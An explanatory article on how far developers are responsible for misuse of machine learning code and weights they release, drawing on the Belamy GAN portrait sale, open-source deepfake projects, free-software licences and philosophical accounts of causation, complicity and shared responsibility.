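# Developer responsibility for misuse of released machine learning software, and the means of limiting it

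## How machine learning software passes from its author to others

Machine learning software gets most of its behaviour from training on data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer writes by hand. Much of it circulates freely, as researchers, hobbyists and companies put code and trained models online. Other people then download them, change them and build things with them, which is called downstream use. Some downstream uses are ones the author never imagined, and others are ones the author would have refused to allow. People debate how far developers are responsible for what strangers do with their work, and what developers can do to stop such uses.

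### The Belamy portrait

On 25 October 2018, Christie's in New York sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a smudged portrait of a fictional man, for $432,500 including fees (Dobush, 2018, *There's Brewing Drama Behind That AI-Generated Painting Christie's Sold for $432,500*). The estimate had been $7,000 to $10,000. The sellers, a collective of three young Frenchmen called Obvious, had made the picture with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. One produces images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

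Much of the code came from Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist who had published it on the code-sharing site GitHub. His project was itself a modified version of a program by the researcher Soumith Chintala, which was based on Ian Goodfellow's invention of the GAN. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) note in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* that none of these people received any of the money.

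It is still somewhat unclear exactly what Obvious took. Barrat's repository held training code, a "scraper" that collects paintings from the website WikiArt, and several networks that Barrat had already trained. Obvious said it had used the code but none of the trained networks, and that it had cleaned the collected pictures by hand, adjusted the design and trained its own network. According to Artnome (2018), a blog on digital art, the artist Tom White ran Barrat's model, got images that looked almost exactly like the portrait, and called the work "appropriation". But White wrote on Twitter that he was not fully convinced Obvious had used Barrat's model, since the same scraper and a similar design would give similar results.

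It is less clear which licence applied. The Daily Dot quoted Barrat describing the code as "Open source with no license so there's no legal stuff I can claim". If that were accurate, the law might have helped him more than he thought, because code published without a licence stays under ordinary copyright and nobody has general permission to copy it. Another Twitter user, however, pointed to an original BSD licence, a short permissive licence that allows commercial use. Simon Stokes, a technology lawyer who wrote about the sale the following month, found a later, stricter condition, in force from 5 June 2018, that barred selling the outputs of the trained networks. In a copy of the project's README file that survives on GitHub, Barrat asks for credit and adds, "Don't sell the outputs of the pre-trained models, modified or not." That wording does not cover a network that Obvious trained for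 itself.

Barrat had also agreed to Obvious using his code. When Obvious wrote to him about it in April 2018, he answered that he was "100% okay with it" and that they owed him no credit. Hyperallergic's *Christie's Sells "AI-Generated" Art for $432,500* prints the exchange, along with Barrat's later statement that he withdrew permission when he realised Obvious was selling the results. He had thought the project was open source. Some weeks after the first messages he asked for credit, which Obvious says it gave him immediately.

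The appropriation was probably lawful. Stokes thought the answer depended on the licence terms at the time and on whatever the two sides had agreed, and both seem to favour Obvious. No court has ruled on it, because Barrat did not sue. He said he was not concerned about money and minded more that serious artists were losing attention to what he called marketers. "I didn't think that anyone would sell those outputs," he told Thompson in *The Artist, The Curator, and the Neural Net*, adding that he was 17 when he posted them. He still planned to publish his models, though he worried that an "Obvious 2" would appear.

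### What an author can release

Barrat's repository contained two different things, and the difference matters more now than it did in 2018. One was source code, the text that programmers write. Anyone who has it can run, read, copy and change it, and can start a fork, a copy that other people develop independently of the original authors. Training code can't make pictures until the recipient has collected data and paid for the computing to train a model.

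Model weights are the numbers that training produces, saved as a file. Anyone who has the weights can use the model without repeating the expensive training. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further to change its behavior, at a small fraction of the original cost. Barrat's README explains how to make a network that paints landscapes start producing abstract ones by training it on abstract art for half an epoch (half of one pass through the new pictures).

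The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers who publish a model's weights often do not release its training code and data. Anyone can download, run and alter such an open-weight model, but they cannot rebuild it without the code and data, so it is less open than an open-source model.

With hosted access, the author releases no files and keeps the weights on their own servers. Users send requests over the internet, and the servers return text or images. Because users never receive the weights, they cannot copy or fork them. They can fine-tune the model only if the host offers that as a service, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT's underlying model in 2023. The host can enforce rules of use, monitor what people do and cut off their access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these three powers in its summary of earlier work on controlled access.

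| What the author releases | What the recipient can do | What the author keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Run, read, copy, change and fork it; train a new model, given data and computing power | Legal rights under the licence |
| Model weights | Run the model in private, copy it, fine-tune it | Legal rights under the licence; often the training code and data |
| Hosted access | Send requests and use the answers; fine-tune only where the host allows it | The weights, sight of the requests, the power to refuse service |

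*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open. One of them is staged release, in which the author widens access step by step. An author can also use two routes at once. *Stable Diffusion*, an image generator from the company Stability AI, was available both through a web application called DreamStudio and as a direct download (*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, 2023). People willing to download the software can then avoid any check that operates only on the hosted version.

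A download is useless to somebody who cannot run it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release, which makes a component available, from access, which covers the computing power, skill and other practical means of using it. Large models need powerful hardware. This limits who can misuse an open-weight model, but the author does not set that limit, and cheaper hardware will loosen it. The need for hardware also explains much of the appeal of publishing weights. Barrat told Thompson that he had needed the computing clusters of the chipmaker Nvidia, where he was an intern, to train a large high-resolution GAN. Sharing the trained network makes it available to people who could never have paid to train it.

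### Why publication is permanent

Barrat said he took back his permission, but this probably achieved little, because a download is a complete copy that runs without further contact with the author. Deleting the original leaves all other copies in place.

One example is the software behind deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another's body. An anonymous Reddit user posted the first widely available face-swapping algorithm. Reddit has since banned the forum where it appeared, but the algorithm became the basis of many open source projects. For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven people involved in one of these projects. One said that if GitHub deleted the code, everyone would still have it on their computers. Another thought deletion would backfire, and recalled that a tool popular with music pirates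 had spread widely after GitHub took it down. Both have a stake in the project continuing, but the first is plainly right that copies would remain.

Widder and colleagues contrast this with Google's decision, after its employees revolted, to stop supplying the US military with AI that could improve the targeting of drone strikes. The decision was politically painful, but the procedure was easy because Google only had to decline to renew a contract, an option that open source authors don't have.

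Free licences, like the technology, limit an author's control over software already released. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, the founding definition of the free software movement, requires that a licence be irrevocable as long as the user has done nothing wrong. An author can put new terms on the next version, but people who received the old version under a free licence keep the old terms. If Barrat's code was first released under a BSD licence, his condition of June 2018 did not bind anyone who already had the code.

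### The four freedoms and the Open Source Definition

Permanence matters so much because of what free licences grant. The GNU Project's definition lists four freedoms that every user must have:

- Freedom 0: to run the program for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how it works and change it, which requires the source code.
- Freedom 2: to pass on copies.
- Freedom 3: to pass on modified versions.

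The four freedoms of free software are numbered from 0 for historical reasons. There were three around 1990, and the movement's founders later decided to state the freedom to run the program explicitly, which they considered more basic than the others. Freedom 0 is also the most directly relevant to misuse, since it means that "it is the user's purpose that matters, not the developer's purpose".

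This does not change the criminal law. Richard Stallman, who started the free software movement, points out in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* that someone who commits fraud with a free program is still guilty of fraud. He also accepts that authors need not write features that lend themselves to activities they dislike. A program that refuses certain inputs can still meet the GNU definition, because Freedoms 1 and 3 allow users to remove the refusal.

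Open source is a related movement with a more practical outlook and nearly the same licences. Its standard is the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006). Clause 5 forbids licences from discriminating against any person or group, with the stated aim of letting the widest range of people contribute. Clause 6 forbids them from restricting use "in a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. Its stated aim is to prevent licences that shut companies out.

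Neither reason has much to do with surveillance or harassment, but the wording covers them. A licence that forbids named uses is not an open source licence, whatever its purpose. Barrat's rule against selling outputs would almost certainly disqualify a licence too. The Open Source Initiative has since applied the principle to machine learning in *The Open Source AI Definition*. The release-candidate text requires that users be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to modify it for any purpose, "including to change its output".

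### Unwelcome use, harmful use and faulty software

Complaints about downstream use tend to run together three things that call for different responses.

Barrat disliked Obvious's use of his software for the Belamy sale, and many people thought the group had behaved badly. Their complaint was about credit and attention, and nobody outside the art world was worse off.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for shoplifting he had not committed, on the basis of a faulty face recognition match. The harm came from a fault in the software, and a more accurate system would have spared him. Moran (2021), in The Gradient's *Machine Learning, Ethics, and Open Source Licensing (Part I/II)*, describes this arrest alongside a case in which the software worked. In the summer of 2020, New York police used face recognition to identify Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist, and sent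 a large number of officers to his home. If the operation wronged Ingram, the harm was use-based, meaning that it came from the purpose the software was used for and not from a defect. A more accurate system would have made him easier to find.

People also disagree about which uses are harmful. Moran reports that activists also used face recognition built with open source libraries, such as Google's *TensorFlow*, to identify police officers at the same protests. Someone who objects to one of these uses may well approve of the other. The harm from deepfakes is harder to dispute. Widder and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without the consent of the person shown, and the software that made them was working as its authors designed it to.

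Widder and colleagues treat fault and use as the ends of a continuum, and real cases do fall in between. Detroit police also arrested Michael Oliver on a false match, although his arms are heavily tattooed and the man in the video had no visible tattoos on his. The software made the error, and people relied on it without a check that would have taken seconds. The distinction is still useful because published code lets outsiders find and repair faults, but it offers no comparable protection against misuse and gives anyone the means to remove safeguards.

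For use-based harm, whether the author is morally or legally responsible for what another person chose to do is a separate question from whether the author could have prevented it. An author may have no duty to intervene even when doing so would be easy, and one who can do nothing today may have had a real choice at release.

People's intuitions are only a rough guide to the first question. Epstein and colleagues asked people to divide responsibility for a piece of AI art that either sold at a prestigious auction house or led to a fine for breaching copyright. Participants assigned most of the responsibility to the artist who trained the system and some to the technologist who wrote the learning algorithm. When the researchers described the AI as an artist instead of a tool, participants shifted responsibility from the human artist to the technologist, even though the technologist had done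 the same work in both versions.

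## Moral responsibility when another person does the harm

Most philosophers who write about blame agree on at least three conditions for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists them: the person must be causally connected to the harm, must have been able to know that the action might lead to it, and must have acted freely.

Developers usually release software by choice, so they can rarely avoid blame by arguing that they did not act freely. It is harder to settle whether they knew enough to be blamed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, philosophers disagree about whether people deserve blame only if they are aware that their conduct is wrong, or whether it is enough that they could have become aware of what makes it wrong. A developer who never considered misuse would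 probably escape blame on the first view, but could be blamed on the second if they could have recognized the risk.

Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse as a kind of misuse becomes well known. The computing article describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and lost control of it because it spread much faster than expected. Worms were new then, so the programmer was arguably not negligent. Nobody would accept the same excuse today. Barrat could fairly say at 17 that he had not expected anyone to sell his networks' pictures. Someone who starts a face-swapping project now cannot fairly say they did not expect abuse, because it has long been clear that most deepfakes are non-consensual pornography.

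That leaves the causal connection. The author's code contributed to the harm, but another adult chose to do it.

### Whether a later choice breaks the link

The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic argument that another person's voluntary choice to do harm breaks the causal link between an earlier act and that harm. They wanted to describe the ordinary idea of a cause, which courts borrow. Michael Moore sets out their view in three steps in the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. First, a cause must be a necessary condition of the harm. Second, because every event has countless necessary conditions, only free, informed, voluntary human acts and freak coincidences qualify as causes. Third, a voluntary act causes the harm only if no other voluntary act or coincidence comes in between; otherwise, the earlier act is only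 a background condition.

Moore gives the example of a man who sets a bomb against a prison wall, knowing that the blast will kill the guard on the other side. The fuse goes out. A stranger walking past sees the bomb and relights the fuse for the pleasure of watching an explosion. Under the standard doctrine, the bomber did not cause the guard's death, even though he foresaw exactly that death.

Another person's act qualifies only if it comes after the first person's, contributes significantly to the harm, and is done from a motive that the first person did not supply. The act must be seriously culpable, which usually means intentional or reckless. It must also be voluntary, meaning that the person controls their own body and no threat, emergency or legal duty compels them. The person must be responsible for their actions, which excludes small children and people who are insane or very drunk.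 A man who downloads a face-swapping program to make sexual images of a colleague will normally meet all these conditions.

In a 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Honoré defended the view that other people's choices limit what we are responsible for. Otherwise, he argued, we would have to share our achievements and failures with everyone who made them possible. A student's exam success would belong equally to the parents, the teacher, the doctor and whoever paid the grant. He also reported the objection that a test suited to explaining why something happened may be the wrong test for deciding who is responsible.

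Honoré concedes that law and morality also hold people responsible for advising, helping or providing opportunities to others, even where we would not naturally say that they caused what the others did. So even on the view most favourable to developers, the user's free choice removes only one ground for holding the developer responsible, which is having caused the harm.

Others think the other person's choice removes less responsibility than that. Du Bois-Pedain's *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) discusses English criminal cases that fit Hart and Honoré's formula badly. The House of Lords treated a drug addict who injected himself as having made a free and informed decision, so his supplier had not caused his death. Yet courts have held attackers responsible for the death of a victim who, after careful thought, refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds. Du Bois-Pedain prefers the philosopher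 Joel Feinberg's principle that the more expectable a person's behaviour is, voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the causal link between the first person's act and the harm.

By that standard, the link between a face-swapping program and sexual deepfakes looks strong, because hardly any use of the program is more predictable. But Feinberg also considered how much pressure the first person put on the second. In *Wallace*, a woman poured acid over a former lover, who was so badly injured that he eventually chose euthanasia in Belgium. Du Bois-Pedain argues that the decision was the woman's at least as much as his, since only the strongest imaginable pressure could have brought him to it. (The jury did not convict the woman of murder.) Software exerts no such pressure, and the man who makes images of his colleague acts on desires he already had. So for most misuse, Feinberg's first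 consideration counts towards the developer's responsibility and his second counts against it. Du Bois-Pedain adds that exerting little pressure does not excuse someone who consciously exploits another person's inclinations. That would apply to a company that advertises an app for undressing women in photographs, but not obviously to a developer who regrets what some users do.

Blomberg (2023) takes the strongest position, in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*. In his main example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and knows that Mouzone murdered the partner of a violent man called Omar, who will very probably take revenge if he finds out. Stringer tells Omar the truth, and Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone and does so. Blomberg argues that Stringer is as blameworthy for the killing as if he had fired the gun himself. A gunman has no direct control over events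 once he has pulled the trigger, since a bird might fly into the bullet's path. We still blame him for the death because he intended and foresaw it and it came about roughly as he expected, and the same is true of Stringer.

Omar's guilt does not reduce Stringer's. Blomberg rejects what he calls the "pie model", in which there is a fixed amount of blame for a wrong, so more blame for one person means less for the others.

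The argument assumes that people can deserve blame for results as well as for what they tried to do, which some philosophers deny. It is strongest when someone intentionally brings about another person's wrongdoing. Blomberg thinks it plausible that someone who does so recklessly or negligently is also to blame for the wrongdoing, though less than fully, but he does not argue the point at length. Nearly every developer whose software people misuse falls into this less certain category.

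### How responsibility passes with an artefact

The philosopher Auke Pols asks when an engineer hands over responsibility for an artefact to its user, and answers by combining two older theories.

In their theory of control, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish two kinds. People have guidance control over an action when they perform it freely, and regulative control when they could also have freely done something else. In their example, Sally is taking a driving lesson in a car with dual controls. She steers right and the car goes right, so she has guidance control. If she had steered left, the instructor would have overridden her, so only the instructor has regulative control. Both are fully responsible for where the car goes, Sally because she steered it there and the instructor because he could have intervened and did not.

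In Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas's theory, a use plan is a sequence of actions with an artefact that achieves a goal. A successful designer constructs at least one use plan and communicates it to users through a manual, icons or the design itself. That plan defines the artefact's standard use, but any other sequence of actions with the artefact that achieves some goal is also a use plan, whether or not the designer thought of it. Designers also have to warn users about anything that cannot be taken for granted, such as a skill users will need.

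Pols's idea is that a use plan carries control with it. Someone who knows nothing about cars can press the right-hand pedal, but only someone who knows what it is for can intentionally accelerate. By communicating the plan, the engineer gives the user guidance control over the artefact, and responsibility follows. An engineer transfers responsibility to a user if five conditions hold:

1. The engineer is morally responsible for the artefact in the first place.
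2. The engineer successfully communicates at least one rational use plan for it to the user.
3. Under normal conditions, it is physically possible to carry out that plan with the artefact.
4. The user is able to carry out the plan.
5. The user has access to the artefact.

The engineer must ensure that conditions 1 to 3 hold. If a new car's brakes fail because of a construction fault that the engineer could have prevented, condition 3 is not met and responsibility stays with the maker. Once all five conditions hold, the user is responsible for the artefact and deserves the blame if she causes harm with it.

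Some of an engineer's duties never pass to the buyer. If an engineer built a torture device, explained it clearly and gave it to a capable buyer, responsibility for the device would, on this account, pass to the buyer. Pols accepts that result but denies that it excuses the engineer. People who enter the profession take on a general duty to protect the public's safety, health and welfare, and anyone who knowingly builds torture devices violates it, whoever ends up using them. Engineers also keep the duty to recall a product when later tests reveal a defect, and perhaps environmental duties such as making the product recyclable.

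### The five conditions and a face-swapping program

A user could download an open source face-swapping program whose documentation describes film effects and parody, and use it to make a sexual video of a former classmate without her consent.

Developers seem to meet condition 1, since they wrote the program and released it. This includes the many open source contributors who are hobbyists. Pols derives an engineer's responsibility partly from the job, but a hobbyist who makes something and gives it to the public is still answerable for doing so. *Infrastructural justice for responsible software engineering* (Robinson, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers of deepfake projects nonetheless deny, in their README files, any responsibility for how people use the code. On Pols's account, developers can pass responsibility on only if they first accept it, so those who say they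 never had any cannot also claim to have transferred it.

They satisfy condition 2 by explaining how to collect pictures of two faces, train the network and convert the video. Robinson and colleagues describe a generally helpful community where experienced coders teach newcomers through tutorials and chat channels, so the communication is probably better than for most commercial products. Condition 3 holds because the program works. It works equally well on anybody's face, and the steps are the same whether or not the person, such as an actor or a classmate, has agreed. The user has a suitable computer and can follow instructions, which satisfies condition 4, and the download satisfies condition 5.

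So responsibility for the program passes to the user. That seems right, because the user picked the victim and made the video. But any responsibility the developers still have must come from the duties that never pass to the user, and Pols discusses those duties only in the easy case of someone who knowingly builds an instrument of torture. A face-swapping program has innocent uses, so whether its release breaches the duty to protect the public depends on how likely abuse is, how bad it would be and what the developers could have done about it. None of the five conditions covers these factors or what the engineer foresaw.

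The five conditions leave out the woman in the video, because Pols deliberately keeps to a simple model with one engineer and one user. A pedestrian is not a party to the sale of a car either, but the driver generally needs a licence and insurance, while the user of a face-swapping program needs neither. The developers and the user can agree between themselves on who controls the program, but not on what they owe her.

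The driving lesson describes the author's position better than the five conditions do. Sally's responsibility did not reduce the instructor's, because he had his own set of pedals. An author who offers a model only through hosted access is in the same position as the instructor, because she can still intervene. Publishing the weights is like removing the instructor's pedals. The author cannot be faulted afterwards for failing to stop a misuse, but publishing was also a free act, and she remains responsible for it.

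### A general model with a company in between

Pols applied the account to a Dutch traffic system. In 2006 the municipality of Abcoude installed a "dosing lock" on a road out of the village to discourage drivers from cutting through. It consisted of a traffic light and an obstacle that rose out of the road whenever the light was red. Within half a year more than forty cars had crashed into it. The engineers had explained the device to the municipality, so on Pols's analysis responsibility had passed from the engineers to the municipality. But the municipality had become a kind of engineer itself by building the device into a road for others to use, and it had not made the new use plan clear to drivers. They assumed they could jump this red light at the risk of a fine, as they could any other.

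A company that builds a product on someone else's model is in the same position as the municipality. Suppose a laboratory publishes the weights of a general language model. A company fine-tunes it into a service that writes sales emails, and one customer uses the service to email pensioners while posing as their bank.

Between the laboratory and the company, conditions 1 and 5 hold, and condition 4 holds if the company has people who can adapt and test a model. Condition 3 is doubtful because the laboratory tested the model it published, and the company will change that model.

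Condition 2 causes the most trouble. A use plan needs a goal, but a general model comes only with instructions to type a request and get text back, so the company has to supply the goal. If "adapt this to your own purposes" counted as a use plan, the laboratory could transfer responsibility for nearly every use while telling its users very little. It is more sensible to say that the laboratory transfers responsibility only for the kinds of use it has properly described, and keeps its responsibility for the rest. A proper description includes the failures the laboratory knows about and how readily the model produces deceptive text.

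All five conditions hold between the company and its customer. The company explained how to write sales emails, and the fraudster follows the same steps with a different goal. The fraudster's version is also a use plan by Houkes and Vermaas's definition, although nobody designed it.

The five conditions are useful for identifying where in such a chain someone failed to pass on important information, as happened at Abcoude. But misuse seldom involves a misunderstanding. The fraudster, for example, understands the email service perfectly well. Pols's account therefore fits faulty or badly explained software much better than it fits use-based harm.

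### Complicity and due care

Theorists of complicity start with the wrong that the user commits and ask who else took part in it. Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally participate in what others do are accountable for it, whether or not their own part made any difference. In *The Deep Structure of Individual Accountability* (2010), he criticizes theories that look at the individual alone and leave out relations to others, which he calls "ethical solipsism". On this view, someone who joins a forum devoted to fake pornography and makes its code run slightly faster would share accountability for what the forum produces, even if nobody needed the improvement. Someone who wrote a general image library on which all the forum's code depends would not, despite contributing far more.

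The verdict on the forum member seems right, but the one on the library's author seems too generous if the author knows about the forum and keeps answering its members' technical questions.

Atenasio (2018), in *Co-responsibility for Individualists*, argues that theories like Kutz's give no compelling reason why participating in a group should make someone responsible for the other members' acts. According to Blomberg, Atenasio thinks people bear that responsibility only if they authorised the others to act on their behalf. A free software licence gives users permission to act for themselves, not on the author's behalf, so on this view almost no author shares responsibility for what users do.

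In 1938, the judge Learned Hand required that an accomplice want the crime to succeed. Others have argued that knowledge is enough, including Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, who treat complicity as a matter of degree. On their account, someone is complicit if they voluntarily contribute to a wrong and know, or should know, that they are doing so. Blame depends on how bad the wrong is and how much the contribution mattered to it. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose increases the blame but isn't required for complicity. Lepora and Goodin discuss aid agencies that fed refugees in camps controlled by the perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide, knowing that some of the help would strengthen those perpetrators.

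This is much closer to the situation of an open source developer, who also has a decent purpose and knows that some of the benefit will go to the wrong people, but not which people. Lepora and Goodin's approach also distinguishes between developers whom Kutz's principle would treat alike. Whoever published the first usable face-swapping code contributed more to later abuse than someone who maintains one of fifty similar forks. However, the approach gives a judgement of how much blame an author deserves, not a clear limit that an author can stay within. It also allows that an aid agency may be complicit and still be right to stay in the camp.

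Biologists have had a related debate about dual-use research, meaning research that could serve both medicine and bioterrorism. Frida Kuhlau and colleagues argue that scientists owe due care, but only to prevent harm that falls within their professional responsibility and ability, that they can reasonably foresee, and that outweighs the benefits of the work. The duty also depends on whether a wrongdoer could reach the same end more easily by other means. The philosopher Heather Douglas similarly argues that scientists have the same duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent, and that the value of knowledge does not exempt them from it. She judges what they should have foreseen by what colleagues in the same field could have foreseen.

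Unlike Pols's account, due care offers a way to judge the release itself. Foreseeability counts heavily against the developers of the face-swapping program, and so does ability, since they could have decided not to publish it. Weighing harm against benefit is harder. A team of volunteers has no good way to estimate how many people will enjoy the parodies and how many will suffer from the pornography, whereas biologists at least tend to have an institution with a committee. But developers can't use uncertainty about the balance as an excuse if they haven't tried to assess it.

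### Many hands and shared responsibility

Software rarely has one author. Even the Belamy portrait drew on the work of several people, and a modern model draws on that of many more. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say who is responsible for what. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, originally in writing about public officials.

The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Investigators found software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and a poor response to accident reports. They concluded that it was hard to blame any one person, because each failure might have been harmless without the others.

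Misuse differs from this because the person at the end of the chain plainly did wrong, and the uncertainty concerns only the people further up. If Blomberg is right that blame is not divided like a pie, it is a mistake to stop with the user, or to assign a developer who was one of two hundred contributors a two-hundredth of the blame. Helen Nissenbaum, who brought Thompson's problem into computing, had a more practical worry. Robinson and colleagues report Nissenbaum's observation that mass-market software licences commonly set out the producer's rights in one section and deny the producer's accountability in another. When people find it hard to identify who was responsible, they can end up arranging matters so that nobody is.

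The political philosopher Iris Young thought that, for some harms, looking for a guilty party was the wrong place to start. Young was writing about sweatshops, where many people who follow accepted rules, from shoppers to factory managers, together sustain a system of exploitation. On Young's social connection model, everyone whose actions help to sustain such a system shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility concerns future action and doesn't depend on blame, though it doesn't excuse anyone who is also guilty in the ordinary sense. How much each person should do depends on their power over the system, the privilege they draw from it, their interest in changing it, and their collective ability, meaning the organisations and resources through which they can act with others.

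Robinson and colleagues apply the model to open source deepfake developers. They attribute power to the platforms that host the code and to the AI influencers who teach people to use it, some of whom earn money from their tutorials. Privilege includes a free education in machine learning. Many newcomers want that education, so much of the harm they contribute to may be unintended. The people whose faces appear in the videos, mostly women, have the greatest interest in change. As an example of collective ability, Robinson and colleagues cite the protest at Google over military drones, in which more than 4,000 employees signed a letter.

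A search for culprits would miss two opportunities that this analysis brings out. The first is to change how community members talk about the people in the videos. Research cited by Robinson and colleagues found that they mostly call them "faces" or "data", a habit that a project's leaders could change. The second is the choice of a project's first licence, which is made by whoever starts the project. Changing the licence later would require the agreement of every contributor, and it would be impossible to trace them all in a scattered group of volunteers. Robinson and colleagues therefore treat the initial choice as one of the few points at which a developer has real influence over later use.

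Young also gave a share of responsibility to the victims, which sounds harsh when the victim is a woman who has just discovered a fake video of herself. Young argued that campaigns run without the people they are meant to help can go wrong, and some anti-sweatshop campaigns had made workers' lives worse. A more serious weakness is that the model doesn't specify how much a person must do to meet their responsibility. A developer who has chosen a licence carefully and objected to the jokes on the forum can't tell from Young's four factors whether publishing the next version is now acceptable.

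Applied to the release of software, these accounts lead to rather different duties:

| Account | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Pols | Make sure the software works as described; explain its use and its known failures; build nothing that betrays the public's safety | Recall or repair it when defects appear |
| Kutz | Stay out of projects with a wrongful shared aim | Leave if the aim becomes wrongful |
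| Lepora and Goodin | Weigh how bad the likely misuse is and how much the release would add to it | Stop giving updates and help to people known to misuse it |
| Kuhlau and colleagues; Douglas | Look for foreseeable misuse; hold back what would do more harm than good | Watch for new dangers and limit further access where possible |
| Thompson; Nissenbaum | Decide who will answer for misuse, and record who made which decision | Explain what happened instead of pointing to the next person in the chain |
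| Young | Choose the licence, the training data and the project's customs with later harm in mind | Work with users, platforms and victims to change what enables the harm |

The right-hand column assumes that the author can still do something. Early in a technology's development, people can steer it but cannot predict its effects, and by the time they know the effects, it is too entrenched to steer. David Collingridge described this difficulty in 1980, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* calls it the dilemma of control. People lose control of most technologies over years, but an author who publishes code or weights loses most of it on the day of the upload. An author who wants to learn from experience therefore has to do so beforehand, from earlier releases, other people's projects or a trial with a small group of users.

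## The reasons developers give for declining responsibility

Developers interviewed about misuse of software often say that someone else should be held responsible for it, or that they can do nothing about it. Few deny that it happens or that it is wrong. Two interview studies record developers' reasons in detail, one in an open source deepfake project and the other among AI engineers more widely.

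### What deepfake developers say

Widder and colleagues chose to study a face-swapping project because its members were unusually willing to discuss ethics. On the project's GitHub page, its leaders argue that the software is good for art, political commentary and learning about AI, and say they refuse to support non-consensual or illegal uses. The project also runs a chat server and a message board, where more than 500 people are often online at once.

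The researchers and the leaders wrote an invitation together, and one leader posted it in the chat server. Eleven people completed interviews, most of which lasted about an hour. The participants included developers, moderators, hobbyists and professional video makers. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, and their median time with the project was two years.

The interviewees were a small group of volunteers from a project that had already taken a public stand, and anyone who used the software for pornography had good reason not to reply. Widder and colleagues also acknowledge that what people say in interviews may differ from what they do. The study is good evidence of the reasons fairly conscientious developers give, but it can't show how common those reasons are.

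Many of those reasons concerned the licence. One leader said that free software comes with no restrictions on use, so the leaders could do nothing about misuse. The project uses the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the same terms. "There is no takesies-backsies," one member said. A moderator thought that giving up open source would kill the project by cutting off free help and ideas.

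Members also thought that nobody could stop the technology, and that if their project closed, people would use one of its competitors. One leader believed that someone had probably used the software to try to influence an election, but said that this person would otherwise have found another program. Others described the software as just a tool. One contributor compared the project to a paint manufacturer, which nobody blames for an offensive painting, and several people mentioned Photoshop.

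One member was less fatalistic and pointed out that people who want to make abusive pornography usually have little interest in how the software works, so a built-in restriction might stop many of them. The leaders had discussed a filter for pornographic images but expected users to remove it or move to an unmoderated fork.

### Refusing to help

The leaders preferred to withhold their help. "Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you," one leader said. Advice from experienced users is valuable because people have to set up the software themselves and do much of the work by hand. The leaders give no advice to anyone who wants to make pornography, and they ban people who ask for it, often after discussing the case in private. Under the chat server's rules, even talking about such material can bring an immediate ban.

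The rule also covers consensual pornography. One leader had no objection to pornography, but did not want to work out in each case whether the person in the video was a willing partner or a neighbour's child. The rule does not conflict with the licence, which gives people the right to run the program but does not entitle them to volunteers' help.

It is hard to tell how much the refusals achieve. Widder and colleagues write that the project's efforts have clear effects, but they relied on what members told them and did not measure whether people made fewer abusive videos. The leader who called refusal the best they could do also admitted that people who make pornography won't mention it. Members said that a rival project links to a pornography site whose forums offer technical support, so people who are turned away can get help there. Refusal probably deters some beginners who need a lot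 of help but has little effect on anyone else.

The leaders' motives were mixed. Google had removed the project from its search results, GitHub had put it behind a login wall, and Discord, which hosts the chat server, had banned some members. One leader said the public statements were a response to this treatment. Another said he wouldn't feel particularly bad about a use he disagreed with, but it would bother him if the result went viral with the project's name attached. The platforms, which could make the project hard to find, seem to have influenced its leaders more than any argument about responsibility did. But the platforms were inconsistent, because the rival project reportedly faced no such restrictions.

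### Engineers who build one part

Developers in companies and universities also declined responsibility because they had built only part of the system. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who work on AI, recruited through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and referrals from other participants. The participants came from eight companies, three universities and six open source projects on four continents, and all but one were men.

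Programmers usually divide a large system into self-contained modules that hide their inner workings, so that someone can work on one module without understanding the others. Widder and Nafus argue that this practice also encourages developers to treat everything outside their own module as somebody else's job. Their participants readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought that people elsewhere in the chain should deal with it.

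One researcher had developed a general method for improving machine learning models and could not think of any abuse specific to it. Another participant compared his work to making pipe-making equipment that a customer uses to make gun barrels, and said he couldn't prevent the harm because "I didn't make the gun". An engineer who had assembled a translation demo from existing components did not take full responsibility for the underlying software, because other people had written it. He also did not think it was his job to deal with biased translations, because the next engineer would know about bias. He held the client who deployed the service ultimately responsible.

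Yet people closer to the client also kept their distance from users. At a company that provides virtual reality services for the defence industry, a technical lead said program managers acted as a buffer between developers and users, which allowed him to "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

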